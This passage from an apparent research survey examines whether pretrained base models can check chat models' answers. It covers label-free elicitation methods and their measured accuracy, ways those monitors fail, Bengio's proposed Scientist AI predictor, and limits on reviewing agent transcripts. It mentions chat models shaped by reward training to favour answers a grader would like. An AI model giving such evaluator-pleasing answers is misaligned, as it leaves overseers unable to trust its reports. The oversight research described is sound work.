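These results support the worry about relying on a chat model to check its own answers, but they do not show that base models judge answers better. The study compares checkpoints taken during reinforcement learning and includes no base model. It covers one run and mostly short coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues did not measure how well any checkpoint recognises a wrong answer. Even if a base model has no tendency to produce what a grader would favour, it may still be poor at judging answers.

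### Drawing judgements from a pretrained model without labels

The simplest way to have a base model judge a proposed answer is to read P(True). *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) found that, without examples in the prompt, pretrained Llama 3.1 models were often no better than chance at judging answers this way, even when the prompt was carefully optimised. The models nevertheless contained much of the relevant knowledge, and the paper introduces a method for extracting it without human labels.

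Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together. For a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it tries to maximise

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\bigl(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples}\bigr) - I(D),$$

where $P$ is the pretrained model's probability, $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the others, as it could if all the labels followed one concept such as mathematical correctness. Giving every example the same label would also make the labels predictable, but the second term penalises this, because two different answers to one sum cannot both be true.

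The search starts from about eight examples with random labels. At each step, the software picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labeled examples, and fixes any contradictions between labels. It keeps the change if the score rises. It also sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, so that the search can recover from early mistakes, but the probability of doing so shrinks over time.

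The researchers then fine-tuned the pretrained model on the labels it had produced. The table compares its accuracy with that of models fine-tuned on other labels.

| What the model judges | Correct or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a solution to a mathematics problem is right (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Whether an answer is true (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
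| Which of two responses is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |

ICM came close to the correct labels on the first two tasks and beat ordinary human annotations on the third. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that methods of this kind work because they choose the labelling that is simplest to describe, as measured by the pretrained model, which protects against overfitting as a good prior does. However, the simplest labelling is not necessarily the correct one.

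Much of the gain requires no elaborate search. In a 2026 follow-up, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues put a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt, which alone closed 53% to 93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. Even with random labels, the examples show the model what kind of document it is continuing. Feeding the model's predictions back as examples and removing contradictions between them closed 83% to 100% of the gap.

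The follow-up also casts doubt on some of the original figures. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, label accuracy reached about 75%, then fell to about 46%. They also found that the TruthfulQA test leaked information, because its consistency rule used the correct labels to decide which answers to a question had to share a label. One obviously false answer could therefore reveal the labels of several others, so the TruthfulQA row probably overstates what the method can do.

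### When the elicited judgement is not about truth

These methods may lead the model to judge something other than truth if another feature divides the examples more obviously. When Wen and colleagues built a test in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for more realistic failures in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. On pretrained Llama 3.1 models, they tested both label-free methods and methods that learn from labels on much easier questions.

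In one test, the prompt included a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. In another, the prompt was a question about whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning.

An overseer is likely to encounter the first problem, because a chat model's message usually endorses its own answer. The base model may respond to that endorsement as it did to the character's agreement, much as chat models are more confident in answers presented as their own. It is safer to copy only the claim into the base model's prompt, without the chat model's assurances.

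Uneven data causes another problem. Most of a good chat model's answers are right, so a sample of them contains few errors to learn from. Canavan and colleagues tested this with sequences of computer commands. Each method had to distinguish malicious sequences from safe ones, using examples that were 99% or 100% safe. Only one method had an AUROC above 0.75, and it did not use those examples. It was a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, using labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. With the 70-billion-parameter model, it reached 0.87. Evidently, a few labels on an easy, unrelated task can help more than thousands of unlabelled examples of the real one.

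The methods also scored political value judgements, which have no correct answer, about as extremely as mathematics solutions. The studies by Wen and Shrivastava measure accuracy, not calibration, so they do not show whether such scores can be compared with the 10% review threshold. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that training a model on its own judgements mainly raises its confidence in solutions it already favoured, and that models' own checks do not reliably separate plausible but flawed reasoning from correct reasoning. An overseer could use an elicited score to rank answers for review, but should not compare it with the threshold before testing it on labelled cases. Canavan and colleagues warn that without such cases, a failure may go unnoticed until it causes serious harm.

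### A predictor trained to estimate what is true

Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero, wants to build an AI system designed for this job. He and his colleagues introduced the idea as Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) and set out a formal version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). They argue that reward training favours answers for their effect on the evaluator, and that pretraining may teach a model to imitate human drives, so they would not consider an ordinary base model a disinterested judge either.

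The proposed predictor would learn from two kinds of statements. Most text would appear in the training data as "this author claimed X on this date", which is true whether or not X is. The form "X is true" would be reserved for direct measurements, proofs and the like, and for hypotheses whose truth the predictor has to infer. For each claim in the data, the predictor must include the claim's truth among the possible explanations for why somebody made it.

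Suppose X has a 50% chance of being true, and a newspaper would report X 90% of the time if it is true and 60% of the time if it is false. A perfect predictor of text gives the report a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 75%. Once the report appears, the probability that X is true is 0.45/0.75 = 60%. The overseer wants the second probability, and Scientist AI would let him ask for it directly, so he wouldn't have to hope that his prompt resembles a reliable kind of document.

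The developers would train the predictor on a fixed dataset and never reward it for what happens after people read its predictions. A separate layer of software would withhold an answer if the predictor estimated that releasing it raised the risk of harm too far. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most

$$C \times R.$$

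Before any training, possible predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and $C$ is the most by which training could multiply that share. If $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is a thousand, the bound is one in a million.

Nobody has measured $R$ or $C$. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers, and that $C$ is small because training does not reward coordinating them. The argument for $R$ starts from randomly initialised networks, so it does not apply to a predictor fine-tuned from an existing base model.

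The theorem also covers only predictors that mislead in a coordinated way. The paper explicitly excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, which are the most common problem for an overseer. According to a separate argument, the predictor's probabilities approach the correct ones, meaning the best estimates from the available data, given enough computation. The step that sorts text into claims and facts exists only as a list of requirements.

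Critics doubt the safety argument too. In a forum discussion of the 2025 proposal, one commenter argued that a powerful system that generates hypotheses about the world will probably form some about itself, and that errors in its world model could produce something equivalent to persistent goals. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, another forum post, argues that the design would run into the same alignment failures as AI agents. Bengio and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that their training never rewards choosing an answer for its effects, which is different from predicting those effects. They concede that a network might hold beliefs that it cannot express in words, which their method would not reveal.

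The proposal remains untested. When LawZero announced the formal argument in July 2026, it described experiments it would like to see but reported no results. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a system that blocks risky actions by other AI models. Until LawZero publishes calibration figures, an overseer can't compare its system's calibration with a base model's.

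### Instructions and long agent transcripts

A base model continues documents, so an instruction such as "be strict and look for hidden errors" may have little effect, while trivial details of the prompt can matter a lot. Shrivastava and colleagues noticed that the prompts in Wen and colleagues' code ended with a space, and removing it improved accuracy. Llama models usually treat a space as part of the word that follows it, so a prompt that ends in a space is most often followed by a number. After "The capital of France is" the model continues with "Paris", but with an extra space at the end it starts to give a distance in kilometres.

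Solved examples are a more dependable way to specify the task. On GSM8K, four examples with random labels raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, to around 61%, and adding more randomly labeled examples did not help. Sixteen correctly labeled examples raised accuracy to about 68%. An overseer who can label sixteen past answers should therefore do so.

Long inputs are difficult for this method, however, because the prompt must hold many examples at once. Anthropic lists this as one of the method's two main limitations in its summary of Wen and colleagues' work. An AI agent's record of a day's programming can fill a prompt by itself, leaving no room for other records as examples.

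Even if the record fits in the context window, the base model has little opportunity to reason through it when it answers in a single token. Finding one false statement among hundreds of steps takes reasoning, and writing that reasoning out can worsen a base model's calibration. The overseer can't rely on the likelihood of the whole record either, because most of its tokens are routine code and formatting. The overseer could instead extract short claims from the record, such as that a certain function returns a sorted list, and ask the base model about each one alongside the relevant code. This would miss errors that only appear when the steps are read together, and any steps the agent left out of the record.

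### Which base models an overseer can use

To compare a chat model with its base model, the overseer needs access to both. Most of the studies described so far used open-weight families that include base versions: Llama from Meta, Gemma from Google, Qwen from Alibaba, Mistral, and Olmo from the Allen Institute for AI. A developer may release base versions for only some sizes, as Alibaba did with Qwen3.

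Companies that sell access to closed models generally don't release the base versions. Wen and colleagues could use the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet because many of them worked at Anthropic, which makes it. For their tests in early 2026, Canavan and colleagues used Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. Someone overseeing a frontier chat model will usually also have to rely on an older, much less capable model from another developer to check its answers. Different training data may help by giving the older model different blind spots, but it will also assign low probability to many right answers because the questions are too hard for it.

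A user who downloads a model's weights can read the probability of every token. Services that run closed models return probabilities for only the most likely tokens, or none at all for Claude and recent Gemini models. These services run chat models, so even full access to their probabilities would not show a base model's probabilities. Companies can change these limits at any time, so a user should check a service's current documentation before designing a review process around it.

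The label "base" is also less informative than it used to be. Wen and colleagues define their pretrained models as having had no supervised fine-tuning, RLHF or other reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's base model meets this definition even though its training data includes instructions, because the definition covers only the stages of training. The Allen Institute documents these instructions, but users cannot check how much such text went into a base model if its developer does not publish the data.

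Instruction text in a base model's training data doesn't necessarily harm calibration, because the model still learns it by next-token prediction, and it probably makes the model easier to prompt. But if chat models wrote that text, the base model has learned from answers shaped by reward training. It may repeat their mistakes with similar confidence, which could make it a less independent check. A quick test is to give the base model a question with no examples and sample twenty continuations. If nearly all of them read like an assistant's reply, the overseer should not assume that the base model's probabilities are independent of post-training. Before relying on them, the overseer should measure how many of the chat model's known errors the base model assigns low probability.
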